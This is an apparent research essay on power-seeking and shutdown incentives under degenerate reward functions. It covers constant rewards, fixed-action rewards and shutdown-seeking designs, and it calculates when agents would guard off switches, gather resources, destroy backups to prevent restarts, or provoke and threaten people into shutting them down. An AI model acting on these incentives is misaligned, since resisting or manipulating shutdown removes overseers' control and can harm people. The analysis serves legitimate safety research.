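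The imitation algorithms received demonstrations by an optimal expert but not the rewards. Freire and colleagues trained each algorithm 15 times. Two implementations of GAIL, a widely used adversarial method, matched the expert when rewards were +1 and did worse than random when they were −1. A third did the opposite. A high score in one environment therefore didn't show that an algorithm had learned anything from the expert.

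They also tested an algorithm that learns from comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour. The clips were the same length and every step had the same reward, so the comparisons contained no information. The algorithm kept the reward function it started with, and its results ranged from random to expert level. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains the general problem. When runs vary in length, adding a constant to the learned reward function can change whether ending the run is desirable, even though the function fits the preferences equally well.

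Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) encountered this problem in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, where they trained a simulated lunar lander with an emergency stop. In one experiment they added a reward of 0 throughout, which should have left the lander's original policy unchanged. When the software treated each stop as a true ending, the lander still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate collapsed. Their explanation is that a stop prevents the agent from collecting the other rewards in its objective. They solved the problem by ending the run but still counting the estimated value of the next state.

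The trained systems in these experiments only approximate optimal policies. The experiments confirm that a constant reward can strongly shape behaviour when runs can end, but they provide no evidence about how often an agent would have such a reward as its goal.

### Three nearly identical programs

Three programs that return a constant reward of 1, 0 or −1 at every step are almost equally long, so a simplicity prior gives them similar weights. If the rewards continue after shutdown, all three are trivial. If they stop at shutdown, a reward of 1 favours survival, 0 is still trivial, and −1 favours ending the run at once.

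The convention also leaves part of the reward's description length uncounted. As a function over the five states, "1 while running and 0 in Shutdown" isn't constant, and a program that computes it has to detect Shutdown. If the reward program stops running when the agent does, it doesn't need instructions for this. A simplicity prior over functions of all the states can therefore give the same goal a quite different weight than a prior over programs that run alongside the agent.

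Suppose constants hold 60 per cent of a simplicity prior, as in the earlier example, and two-thirds of that weight falls on positive numbers. Stopping the payments at shutdown then raises the maximum weight that can strictly favour waiting from 40 to 80 per cent. The balance between positive and negative numbers depends on how the chosen machine encodes them. If a minus sign adds one bit, −1 gets half the weight of 1. If the machine allows only rewards from 0 to 1, no constant favours shutdown.

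Fixing Shutdown's reward at 0 also affects rewards that aren't constant. The earlier 2/3 probability that a far-sighted agent prefers waiting applies when Shutdown's reward is random too. If Shutdown always pays 0 and the rewards of A and B are drawn evenly between −1 and 1, the probability is 3/4, because waiting is better unless both are negative. If they are drawn between 0 and 1 instead, the probability is 1. Turner and colleagues avoid this bias by letting Shutdown have any reward, like the other states. When rewards are mostly positive, this makes their count fairer to shutdown than the usual software convention.

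### Staying in operation without gaining options

A positive payment that stops at shutdown gives the agent a reason to stay in operation, and so a reason for at least that part of power-seeking as defined above. But any safe endless loop gives the maximum return. In the five-state environment, the agent can go to A and stay there forever with no options left, and no other policy gives a higher return.

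Pronovost and colleagues saw a similar result in the lunar lander. The supervisor intervened if the lander descended too fast near the ground. One training method that rewarded only avoiding interventions produced landers that stayed away from the ground altogether.

Survival and variety can conflict. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) describes agents that value having many different future paths and avoid death because it leaves only one. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) compares an agent of this kind with one based on active inference, a theory in which agents try to reach preferred states and reduce uncertainty. As the researchers raised a precision setting, the active inference agent survived longer but explored less, eventually settling near one food source. At a setting where the two agents lived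 about equally long, the variety-seeking agent travelled between food sources 13.3 times per thousand steps and the active inference agent 3.8 times. Neither agent had a constant reward, but the comparison shows that agents with similar survival can explore very different amounts.

Under a constant positive payment, more resources raise the agent's expected return only if they lower the risk of the run ending. If that risk is h at every step and c = 1, the expected return is 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)). At γ = 0.99, cutting the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the return from about 50 to 91. At a risk of 0.01 per cent, the return is about 99, and eliminating the risk would add only about 1. The agent would then turn down resources that eliminate the risk if getting them carried a one-off 2 per cent chance of ending the run.

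A more patient agent would accept the same 2 per cent chance of losing everything to remove a risk of 0.01 per cent per step. At γ = 0.9999, that risk halves the return, from 10,000 to about 5,000, which is far more than the gamble would lose on average. If people might switch the agent off, it may have good reason to gather resources and guard the switch, even though neither is part of its goal.

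A positive payment is therefore not always a degenerate reward. In the five-state environment it is trivially satisfiable, because "always go right" is optimal. In a world with many changing dangers, the best policy for staying in operation may be very complicated, even though the reward program is still one line long.

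## Rewards for repeating one fixed action

A constant reward pays the same for every action. A program that pays for only one action is hardly longer. Choose an action a*, and let

R(s, a) = 1 if a = a*, and 0 otherwise.

The program ignores the state s and only compares the agent's current action with a*.

In the five-state environment, let a* be left, and suppose for now that an agent in Shutdown can still go left and collect the reward, although the move has no other effect. At γ = 0.9, always going left returns 10 and always going right returns 0, so the reward isn't trivial, but it is trivially satisfiable. No step gives a reward above 1, so no policy can return more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). Always going left achieves this maximum from every state, provided that left is always available and the run never ends.

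The best return is the same from every state, so the agent gains nothing by moving to a state with more options. But it isn't indifferent to such a move, as an agent with a constant reward would be, because it loses a reward of 1 on every step it spends on another action and can't make up the loss later.

Whether the agent stays in operation then depends on where its action happens to lead:

| Action that pays 1 | Best return from shutting down | Best return from waiting | Optimal first action |
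|---|---|---|---|
| left | 10 | 9 | shut down |
| right | 9 | 10 | wait |

The gap is 1 at every discount factor, because an agent that goes the wrong way at Start misses one reward and can still collect all the later ones wherever it ends up.

### Shah's construction

Rohin Shah's construction, mentioned earlier, does the same for any policy π. If h is the agent's history, meaning everything it has observed and done so far, the utility function is

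U(h, a) = 1 if π takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

Every policy maximises a function of this kind, so knowing only that an agent is a utility maximiser doesn't tell us how it behaves. (Whether U counts as a goal, given that it isn't about outcomes, is a separate question.) AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* points out that Shah wasn't the first to notice this. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* extends the idea to every object in the universe, since each one maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever its behaviour actually causes.

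Shah gave three examples of agents that maximise utility in this sense without seeming to pursue anything:

- a robot that constantly twitches
- an agent that always chooses the action starting with the letter "A"
- an agent that follows a randomly generated policy, with an arbitrary action for every possible history.

Utility functions that reward an agent for following a particular policy differ greatly in description length. Suppose U returns 1 only when the agent takes the action that policy π would take. A program for U needs only a program for π and a few instructions to compare π's action with the agent's. Conversely, a program for U can be turned into one for π by adding instructions that try each action until U returns 1. The description lengths of U and π are therefore equal up to a constant.

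The reward function for a robot that repeats one twitch is very short. The function for the "A" agent is nearly as short if the reward program receives the actions' names as text. If the program receives only numbers, it must also specify which numbers stand for names that begin with "A".

A random policy, by contrast, almost always needs a long program. Suppose the agent has two actions, a run lasts 20 steps, and the agent observes only its own past actions. It can then face 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 different histories when choosing an action. A random policy contains one bit for each history, so almost no such policy has a program much shorter than a million bits.

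The twitching robot could belong in either group, depending on where its random numbers come from. When a commenter asked how it worked, Shah settled on a random number generator connected to the motors. If each of 1,000 twitches is a random choice between two movements, a function that rewards exactly those movements will almost always need about 1,000 bits. If the numbers come from a short pseudorandom program with a short starting value, the twitches look just as irregular, but the function is short.

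Shah's construction therefore turns every policy that doesn't seek power into a reward that doesn't lead to power-seeking. But a simplicity prior gives much weight only to the rewards built from policies with short programs, and rewards for repeating one fixed action are the clearest example.

### Why the reward has to read actions

Turner and colleagues' theorems concern rewards that depend only on the state. In the five-state environment, no such reward can express "always go left", because left and right have the same effect in Shutdown, so the two actions must have equal value there.

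A reward over states can favour left only through the states that left leads to. For example, a reward of 1 in Shutdown and A, and 0 elsewhere, makes left the better action at Start (9 against 8.1) and at Fork (9 against 0). But the program that computes this reward has to identify two states, and it would stop working if left led somewhere else. In an environment with a million states, such a program might need a long list of states.

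The reward that depends on the action works unchanged in every endless environment where the action "left" is always available. Many tasks need different reward functions in different environments. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that a task can be expressible in each of several environments separately even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them.

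Rewarding the current action isn't enough for some tasks that sound almost the same as repeating one fixed action. Abel and colleagues consider "always move in the same direction" on a grid, where the agent may pick any of four directions but has to stick to it. They show that no Markov reward function makes those four policies better than all others. A Markov reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so it can't take the agent's earlier actions into account.

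*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) explains why, with only two actions, no nontrivial reward can make both "always go left" and "always go right" optimal from every state. If two policies are both optimal from every state, then both of their actions are optimal in every state, and any policy that mixes those actions is optimal too. With only left and right to choose from, that includes every policy, so the reward would be trivial. A reward for going in one specified direction avoids the problem because only one action is optimal in each state.

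Another solution is to put more information into the state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) reports that a simple procedure of this kind resolves a similar counterexample, in which the agent must take different actions in two states.

For the fixed-action reward, the state only has to record the agent's last action. In the five-state environment this gives eight reachable states:

- Start, before any action
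- Fork, reached by going right
- two versions each of Shutdown, A and B, one for each last action.

A reward over states can now express the goal by giving 1 in each of the three states that record "left", although the reward arrives one step late.

The orbit argument still holds with this addition. The reward's orbit has 56 members, one for each way of placing three 1s among eight states. If the agent maximises its average reward per step, waiting is strictly better under 20 members, shutting down is strictly better under four, and the two tie under the other 32. The fixed-action reward is one of the ties, because the agent can repeat the rewarded action forever in any end state.

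### The dispute over the action log

Ofer's log records every action instead of only the last, which undermines the argument. But Turner pointed out that if the rewards are drawn at random for the original states and then carried over to the enlarged environment, none of them depends on the log, and most still favour avoiding shutdown. This majority disappears only when every combination of state and log gets its own independent reward.

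Turner had blamed how easily a reward can single out action sequences in a log, but Ofer asked why a log should be special. He imagined a robot in a room with a security camera. If the recorded video is part of the state, it shows what the robot did and can serve as a log. He argued that complex environments may often contain such records by accident. For example, in a deterministic world whose laws can be run backwards, one can usually work out past actions from the present state.

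Turner replied that a destroyed robot can no longer affect the camera's video, so the usual reasons to avoid destruction apply. The log, however, keeps recording even after the robot is destroyed, which he called supernatural. Ofer answered that the robot could instead be locked in a box, where it could still act but couldn't affect anything outside. He argued that this amounts to being dead if the box is a small enough part of the environment. Turner found the camera example interesting but had decided to spend no more time on the exchange.

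A more ordinary example from the forum discussions is a sales chatbot whose state is all the text the bot and the customer have written so far. A designer has to decide whether that text includes messages the bot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. If it does, the log can keep growing after the bot's influence has ended.

With a fixed-action reward, Turner's distinction affects whether the agent loses reward when it is destroyed. If the reward is computed from a log that outlasts the agent, the agent loses nothing, because the log can keep recording button presses forever. If the reward depends on video of the robot pressing a real button, the reward stops when the robot is destroyed. A robot locked in Ofer's box loses no reward if it can still press its button, so it has no reason to resist being locked up, but it may have a reason to resist being destroyed.

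In the five-state environment, if going left in Shutdown no longer earns reward, the agent rewarded for going left gets 1 from shutting down and 9 from waiting, so it now waits.

### When repairs are worth an unpaid step

A commenter on Shah's post worried that a robot that wanted to keep twitching might try to gain control of resources, since a broken robot can't twitch. Shah replied that his robot wasn't trying to make future twitches more likely. If it broke down, one could say that it had been maximising a function that assigned 1 to breaking at that moment. But he agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to maximise how much it twitches would be a threat.

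Shah's reply holds for his robot because he fixed its behaviour first and then found a reward function that fit it. The simplicity argument instead starts with a short reward function and derives an optimal agent's behaviour from it. An optimal agent with a reward of 1 per twitch does take future twitches into account.

Suppose a machine receives a reward of 1 each time it presses a button, but each press ends the run with probability p. The press that ends the run is still rewarded, but there is no reward afterwards. Instead of pressing, the machine can use one safe, unrewarded step to make a repair that permanently removes the risk.

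Always pressing without a repair returns 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)), the same as a constant reward of 1 under the same risk. If the machine repairs first, it gets no reward on the first step and then presses forever, which returns γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 and p = 0.05, pressing without a repair returns about 16.8 and repairing first returns 99.

Repairing is better when

γ/(1 − γ) > 1/(1 − γ + γp).

Both denominators are positive, so multiplying out gives γ(1 − γ) + γ²p > 1 − γ. Subtracting γ(1 − γ) from both sides leaves γ²p > (1 − γ)², or

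p > ((1 − γ)/γ)².

The machine faces the same choice after every press it survives, so if repairing is worthwhile at all, it is worthwhile immediately.

| Discount factor γ | Risk per press above which repair is optimal |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | never |
| 0.5 | never |
| 0.9 | about 0.012 |
| 0.99 | about 0.0001 |
| 0.999 | about 0.000001 |

The threshold is a square because the weight a machine gives to future rewards affects it in two ways. A machine that gives them more weight loses more when a run ends, and it also counts more of the future steps on which the run could end. Making the repair always means giving up exactly one reward.

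Another commenter proposed giving the twitching robot a utility function that weights each twitch a third as much as the one before. This corresponds to γ = 1/3, so all future twitches together are worth at most half as much as twitching now. Such a robot never stops to repair itself, even if its next twitch is certain to be its last.

At γ = 0.99, by contrast, the machine would accept a much longer repair. If the repair took k steps without reward instead of one, it would return 0.99^k × 100, which stays above 16.8 for k up to 177. With a 5 per cent risk per press, the machine would therefore spend up to 177 steps gathering tools or disabling an off switch before pressing the button once. As with constant rewards that stop at shutdown, a very short reward program can give an agent a reason to protect itself. But this machine gives up some reward while it protects itself, so it ignores small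 risks. If it could press and repair in the same step, any risk at all would make the repair worthwhile.

The returns are the same if the machine keeps running but the button jams permanently with probability p, so this can happen without the run ending. Rewarding the signal to press is safer in this respect than rewarding the press itself, because a broken wire stops the press but not the signal.

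### Versions of the reward that never favour repair

Small changes to the reward function remove the reason to repair. Skalse and colleagues prove that any policy is optimal under some reward function, using one that gives 0 for the policy's own actions and −1 for all others. In an endless run, this reward function differs from Shah's only by a constant. When the run can end, the constant matters because the machine gets 0 both for pressing and after the end.

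*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) gave an earlier version to show that a reward function for well-behaved agents exists in principle. That function rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its whole history belongs to a chosen set. A coauthor later pointed out to Shah that this is stricter than rewarding each correct action separately. If each action is rewarded separately, an agent might depart from the policy for a while to avoid the end of the run, whereas under the stricter rule one departure forfeits all later reward. Shah agreed and explained that he had been assuming runs that never end, for which either version works.

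For the machine with γ = 0.99 and p = 0.05, the three versions give:

| Reward | Pressing without a repair | Repairing first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for pressing, 0 for anything else | 16.8 | 99 |
| 0 for pressing, −1 for anything else | 0 | −1 |
| 1 for pressing, but 0 forever after any other action | 16.8 | 0 |

The second version is about as short as the first, but whether it favours repair depends on how the run stops. If the button jams and the machine keeps running, every later step carries a penalty of 1. Pressing without a repair then returns about −83.2, so the machine repairs first. The third version never favours repair in either case, but the state must record whether the agent has ever done anything else. This takes only one extra bit of memory and a slightly longer program.

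In all these cases, the original reward gives an agent no reason to delay pressing for a repair, resource or extra option if always pressing from its current state already returns at least γ/(1 − γ). No return can exceed 1/(1 − γ), and even the shortest detour adds one unrewarded step, which lowers the maximum to γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the threshold is 99 out of a possible 100. An agent whose action is always available in a run that never ends meets this condition everywhere. So does any agent that can press now and has γ of 1/2 or less, since γ/(1 − γ) is then at most 1. An agent with a higher γ whose presses might run out also has no reason to seek options if nothing it can do would reduce that risk. If it can reduce the risk, whether the fixed-action reward favours self-protection depends on the size of the risk and how many rewards the agent must give up to remove it.

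## Rewards for entering a shutdown state

A fixed-action reward leads to shutdown only if the rewarded action happens to go there. A reward for shutdown itself is just as easy to write down:

R(s) = 1 if s is Shutdown, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that reaches Shutdown after k steps and stays there has the return

γ^k + γ^(k+1) + γ^(k+2) + … = γ^k/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.9, the return is 9 from one step away, 8.1 from two steps away and about 3.5 from ten. Each step of delay reduces the return by a tenth, so the agent takes the quickest route.

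When Shutdown is one step away, going there yields a return of γ/(1 − γ), and any other first action yields at most γ²/(1 − γ), which is γ less. The loss is larger in the five-state environment, where waiting puts Shutdown out of reach and yields 0. An agent with this reward therefore strictly prefers not to keep its options open, whereas an agent with a constant reward is indifferent. If constant rewards hold 10 per cent of a simplicity prior, that weight adds no support for waiting, but the same weight on the shutdown reward would cancel out another 10 per cent that favours waiting.

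For an agent that maximises its average reward per step, all policies that are certain to reach Shutdown eventually tie, because each has an average reward of 1 however many steps it takes. A policy that reaches Shutdown with probability p has an average reward of p. The agent therefore maximises its probability of eventually shutting down, but is indifferent to what it does before then.

A single reward of 1 on entering Shutdown gives a return of γ^k, which ranks policies in the same way as γ^k/(1 − γ). The reward has to depend on the transition into Shutdown, because a reward for the state alone would be given again at every later step. The two versions differ under average reward, where a single reward adds nothing to the average over an endless run, so every policy ties, including those that never shut down. The single reward is easier to implement in software that stops giving rewards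 when the run ends, as is the reward of −1 per running step that produced suicidal agents earlier.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of power, called POWER, depends on the goals it averages over. If this reward is the only goal, Shutdown has a POWER of 1, the highest possible value, and Fork has a POWER of 0.

### How a program picks out shutdown

The program for this reward has to recognise one state. If it identifies states by number, specifying Shutdown takes as many bits as specifying any other state, or about 20 bits in an environment with a million states. There may be a shorter description of Shutdown.

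One candidate description of the shutdown state is "the state that no action changes". A program that uses it needs access to the environment's transitions, and in the five-state environment the description also fits A and B. Giving a reward of 1 in all three absorbing states still favours shutdown at γ = 0.9, with a discounted return of 9 compared with 8.1 for A or B, but only because Shutdown is one step closer. All three states tie if the agent maximises average reward instead.

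The length of the program also depends on the observation that the agent receives after shutdown, although Martin and colleagues note that the choice of observation in their death percept doesn't matter to the agent. If the observation is all zeros, a test for it is very short, while a patternless observation might take thousands of bits to specify. However, a robot that is still running may also see all zeros if its camera is covered.

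As a third option, the philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024) suggest in *Shutdown-seeking AI* defining shutdown as computing power use below some threshold. This definition takes only a short program if the agent already has a meter for its computing power use.

Shutdown can also consist of many states. In Turner and colleagues' version of Pac-Man, the "game over" state shows the final position of everything on the board, so each final arrangement is a separate state. A program that rewards all of these states needs a test for "game over". If it rewards only one, the player has a reason to stay alive until it can be caught with the board in exactly that arrangement.

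### Shutdown's share among end states

Suppose there are N rival end states, all reachable by waiting, and a reward for any one of them takes d more bits to describe than the reward for Shutdown. Each rival then has 2^−d times the weight of the shutdown reward, whose share of the total is

1/(1 + N × 2^−d).

With two rivals, as in the five-state environment, the share is 1/3 if all three descriptions are equally long, which matches the plain count. The share rises to 1/2 if each rival's description is one bit longer, and to 0.8 if each is three bits longer.

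| Rival end states | Share at d = 0 | Share at d = 1 | Share at d = 3 | Share at d = 10 | d needed for half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.998 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.51 | about 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 | 0.000008 | 0.001 | about 20 |

The break-even point, d = log₂ N, is also roughly the number of bits needed to pick one of N states by number, so having many rivals may not lower Shutdown's share. Suppose a program uses a bits to name Shutdown. To name a rival, it uses b bits to indicate that a number follows and log₂ N bits for the number. Then d = b − a + log₂ N, and Shutdown's share is 1/(1 + 2^(a−b)), which doesn't depend on N. The share is 1/2 if a = b, 8/9 if Shutdown's name is three bits shorter than the indicator, and 1/9 if it is three bits longer.

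This assumes that every rival needs a number to describe it. Some rivals will have short descriptions of their own, and if even one is as short as Shutdown's, Shutdown's share is at most one half. The calculation also leaves out rewards for states the agent only passes through. At γ = 0.9, a reward for Fork adds to the weight in favour of waiting.

Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár used a similar count to argue that trained agents may avoid shutdown in unfamiliar situations. Like Turner and colleagues, they swapped rewards, in their case between the shutdown state and a recurrent state (one that some policy is sure to return to). They assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function consistent with its training, so each extra recurrent state makes shutdown less likely to be optimal. For functions that reward only one state, this corresponds to d = 0.

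In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues, for example, that a system that has learned not to steal garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never seen one. A simplicity prior abandons equal likelihood for a different reason, and whether it favors shutdown depends on whether shutdown is easier to describe than the alternatives.

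### Giving an AI the goal of shutting down

Goldstein and Robinson propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. To make such a system useful, its designers put obstacles between it and shutdown and remove them in exchange for work. In one example, the off button is in a safe with a cryptographic lock. The system does tasks for people so that they will open the safe. If it gains a dangerous ability such as hacking, it uses that ability to open the safe and shut itself down.

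They claim three benefits:

- Shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and designers can train for it by rewarding a system whenever it presses an off button.
- The system can't keep securing its goal after achieving it. An agent that wants a thousand paperclips may go on counting them forever in case it made a mistake, but an agent that has shut down does nothing more.
- The goal works as a tripwire, because a system that gains a dangerous ability reveals this by shutting down.

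They add that an agent can't wrongly believe it has ceased to exist, since it has to exist to believe anything. This removes one reason to keep checking, though the agent can still be wrong about whether its shutdown plan will work.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* answers an older worry that a competent agent would resist being turned off, but an agent that seeks shutdown still fails a common definition of good behaviour. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for agents that shut down when someone presses a button, don't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursue their goals competently. He proves that, under certain assumptions about an agent's preferences, the agent will try to prevent the pressing if it prefers what happens when the button stays unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what happens afterwards. An agent with the shutdown reward will press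 the button. Thorstad drops the ban on causing shutdown from his own definition, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe.

*Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that always seeks immediate shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson try to make such an agent useful by blocking the short route to shutdown. But this may give the agent reason to gain the things that a shutdown reward seems to make pointless.

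### When the off switch is locked

Suppose the agent can try to force a lock on its off switch. Each attempt takes one step and succeeds with probability p, in which case the agent is in Shutdown at the next step. If it keeps trying, its expected return is

γp/(1 − γ(1 − p)) × 1/(1 − γ).

Alternatively, the agent can spend m steps gathering tools that are certain to open the lock on the first attempt, which returns γ^(m+1)/(1 − γ). Gathering tools is better when

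γ^m > p/(1 − γ(1 − p)).

With p = 0.01, this makes it worthwhile to spend up to 22 steps on tools at γ = 0.9, 68 at γ = 0.99 and 94 at γ = 0.999. This maximum approaches 99 as γ approaches 1, because forcing the lock takes 100 steps on average. If the lock can't be forced at all, any preparation that might open it is worthwhile, however long it takes.

Conitzer (2026) makes the same point informally in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. An agent that seeks shutdown may accumulate power while it is unable to shut down, possibly in order to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson concede that their system might seem more motivated than others to develop dangerous abilities. They reply that it would use them only to shut down, and that most other goals give an agent reason to develop such abilities anyway. This may be a good defence of the proposal's safety, but it means accepting that a shutdown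 reward can favour gaining options.

They also consider an agent that gets only one attempt at shutdown. Because it expects failure to be permanent, it might try to disempower humanity first. Suppose an immediate attempt has a 0.9 probability of success, and preparation raises this to 0.99. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the agent would prepare for at most 9 steps, but with γ = 0.9999 it would prepare for up to 953. An agent that maximises average reward would prepare for however long it took.

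Goldstein and Robinson answer that people might notice the preparation and block the agent, so a reasonable attempt without preparation would be more reliable. In this example, that is true for the average-reward agent if the chance of being blocked is above about 9 per cent. A very capable agent might keep the chance below that. Goldstein and Robinson also suggest that people who notice an attempt to disempower them could let the agent shut down.

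If the agent has no chance of reaching Shutdown, every policy returns 0 and the reward is trivial. Conitzer's design therefore adds a secondary objective of helping people. It places the AI inside two sandboxes, which are barriers that limit what a program can affect. Any worrying ability should be enough to break out of the inner sandbox, and the off button is just outside it. For instance, the designers might create a website that shuts the AI down when it visits, so that unrestricted internet access leads directly to shutdown.

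Conitzer worries that the AI might spend all its time trying to escape, but expects that designers can make it optimal to give up after a short while. That depends on how they combine the two objectives. If shutdown always takes priority, an agent with even a tiny chance of escaping should keep trying. It gives up only if the secondary objective has enough weight to offset that chance.

A designer also has to choose between rewarding the button press and rewarding shutdown. A reward for pressing the button is a fixed-action reward, so the agent may disable the button's effect and press it forever. A reward for shutdown may lead the agent to turn itself off in another way, such as by blowing up the world. Conitzer suggests the goal of shutting down by pressing the button, which rules out both outcomes but needs a slightly longer description.

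*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) points out that an agent rewarded for steps towards shutdown may stay on to keep collecting those rewards. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for entering Shutdown and b each time it checks the wiring of the off switch. At γ = 0.9, checking forever gives a return of 10b, so the agent never shuts down if b is more than 0.1.

### When operators restart the agent

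If operators can turn the agent back on, Shutdown is no longer absorbing. Suppose that while the agent is off, there is a probability r at each step that it restarts one step away from Shutdown. If it shuts down again every time, its return from the start is

γ/[(1 − γ)(1 + γr)],

compared with γ/(1 − γ) if nobody could restart it. Now suppose the agent can spend m steps making restarts impossible before it shuts down, for example by destroying its backup copies. This is worthwhile when γ^m > 1/(1 + γr).

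| Chance of a restart per step | Longest worthwhile sabotage at γ = 0.99 | Longest worthwhile sabotage at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | 99 steps |
| 0.1 | 9 steps | 952 steps |
| 0.5 | 40 steps | 4,054 steps |

An impatient agent rewarded for entering a shutdown state may shut down repeatedly and let people restart it, while a patient one takes steps to stay off. The agent can reach the off button at any time, so its incentive to stay off doesn't come from being prevented from shutting down.

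The single reward on entry now has the opposite effect. If every entry earns 1, each restart lets the agent earn another reward, so it has reason to make restarts as quick and reliable as possible. Goldstein and Robinson warn that training might accidentally produce an agent that maximises how many times it shuts down. Rewarding only the first entry would avoid both incentives, but the state would have to record whether the agent had shut down before. After a restart, such an agent would be indifferent between all policies.

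Goldstein and Robinson think that an agent seeking temporary shutdown might build defences so that nobody could permanently disable it while it was off, especially if it had another goal to return to. They think that an agent seeking permanent shutdown may have less reason to secure its position. The restart calculation suggests that this depends on whether the operators would revive the agent. If they are likely to, the agent has a reason to disable them or their equipment before it shuts down.

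The agent's behavior also depends on what it counts as itself. Goldstein and Robinson mention that an agent that considers itself identical to all its copies might try to destroy the world to make sure they are all off. Conitzer adds that under some theories of rational choice, an agent might help similar AIs shut down because its own choice is evidence that they would do the same for it.

Operators might also restart the system on purpose with a stronger lock, to get more work out of it. Conitzer asks what would have to be true for the safety valve to guarantee that nobody ever builds a dangerous AI, and gives an informal proof from four assumptions. For every dangerous level of ability, there must be a lower level such that:

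- an AI at the lower level or above can break out of the inner sandbox
- developers test an AI between the two levels before they try more powerful ones
- that AI breaks out and presses the button immediately
- the developers then stop building stronger AI.

Only the third assumption concerns the AI's goal, and it is false if the AI first spends time preventing a restart. Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and presents the proof to show how hard it is to make the arrangement foolproof.

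### Provoking people into pressing the button

Nate Soares and colleagues argued in 2015 that an agent that values shutdown would have an incentive to manipulate people into shutting it down. Such an agent wouldn't need to be able to shut itself down if it could get someone else to do it.

Suppose people promise to shut the agent down after a task that takes 100 steps, but will do so within two steps if it does something alarming. At γ = 0.99, finishing the task is worth 0.99^100, or about 0.37 of the return from being off already, and causing alarm is worth about 0.98. Even if the agent would never be shut down after a failed attempt, causing alarm would be better if it worked more than about 37 per cent of the time. People usually respond to a misbehaving machine by turning it off, which would reward this agent for misbehaving.

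Goldstein and Robinson see this as a problem with the environment's design. If a system that should draw cute animals produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off, people have lost little and can adjust the next version. One adjustment they suggest is a slow shutdown. People would cut the system's computing power until it is barely running and can do nothing to speed up the shutdown. If this delays shutdown by 200 steps in the example above, provocation is worth 0.99^202, or about 0.13, and doing the task is worth more.

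Delay does little to deter a patient agent, however. At γ = 0.9999, the same slow shutdown makes provocation only about 1 per cent worse than finishing the task. If the task has more than a 1 per cent chance of failing and leaving the agent on forever, a provocation that is sure to work is the better choice for the agent. Under average reward, delay has no effect.

Commenters on an early draft of the paper worried about threats and serious harm rather than disturbing pictures. If an agent threatens to blow up a building, people may respond by shutting it down. That would defeat the purpose of an agent that wants to make staples, but it is what a shutdown-seeking agent wants. One commenter replied that people should commit to complying with plausible threats at once, so that the agent would not need to carry them out. This limits the damage from an agent that makes threats first, but not from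 one that finds causing harm a more reliable way to get attention.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that manipulation would be a decisive objection only if nobody could design an environment that makes useful work the best route to shutdown. They are open to the possibility that nobody could do this for superintelligent systems. They also suggest using shutdown-seeking systems only during development and giving deployed systems other goals. Deployed systems would then not keep getting themselves turned off, but they would also lack the tripwire.

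### Resting places that can be defended

An agent can also remain in states other than shutdown. Turner and colleagues call a state a 1-cycle if at least one action leads from it back to itself, and a terminal state if every action does. A robot standing idle in the middle of a room is in a 1-cycle but not a terminal state, because it can stay there indefinitely but can also leave.

They prove that under most reward functions, an agent maximising average reward doesn't settle in any particular 1-cycle if it can reach enough others. The agent may still pass through the middle of the room on its way elsewhere, but it can't leave Shutdown, so it has to avoid entering that state at all.

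A reward of 1 for being in the middle of the room is in the same orbit as the shutdown reward, and its program may be about as short. If nothing disturbs the room, the two rewards lead to similarly dull behaviour, because the agent takes the quickest route to the rewarded state and stays there. But if someone might move the robot or switch it off, a robot in the middle of the room could lose reward and, unlike one that has shut down, can still act to prevent this. It may get more reward by briefly leaving its spot to lock the door, as with the repair of the button-pressing machine.

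An agent that has shut down can't defend its position, so it has to set up any defence beforehand, whereas the robot can keep defending its spot for as long as it runs. This difference matters if the reward program uses a short description of shutdown, such as one that only tests for an observation of all zeros. Covering the camera may then earn as much per step as shutting down, and an agent that does this is still running and has a reason to stop people from removing the cover.

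## How much simplicity weight these rewards take

A simplicity prior gives some weight to every computable reward function, so degenerate rewards have a positive share of it on every universal machine (one that can run the programs of any other machine). They never have the whole prior, because rewards that only a complicated policy can maximise also have programs. Estimating their share more precisely requires choosing a particular machine.

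### Why no percentage holds on every machine

The forum post *the probability of an event under a simplicity prior* shows that the choice of machine can push the probability of a fixed class of functions arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, as long as the class contains some functions but not all. One can do this by modifying an ordinary universal machine so that its shortest programs all compute one chosen function.

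For example, suppose that on a new machine the one-bit program "1" outputs the zero reward. Every other program has to begin with ten 0s, after which the new machine runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. The new machine is still universal. The zero reward now has a weight of 1/2. All the other functions together have at most 1/1,024, because their descriptions are ten bits longer than before and their weights originally added up to at most 1. The zero reward's share is therefore at least

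(1/2)/(1/2 + 1/1,024) ≈ 99.8 per cent.

If the program "1" outputs some non-degenerate reward instead, degenerate rewards get at most 0.2 per cent between them.

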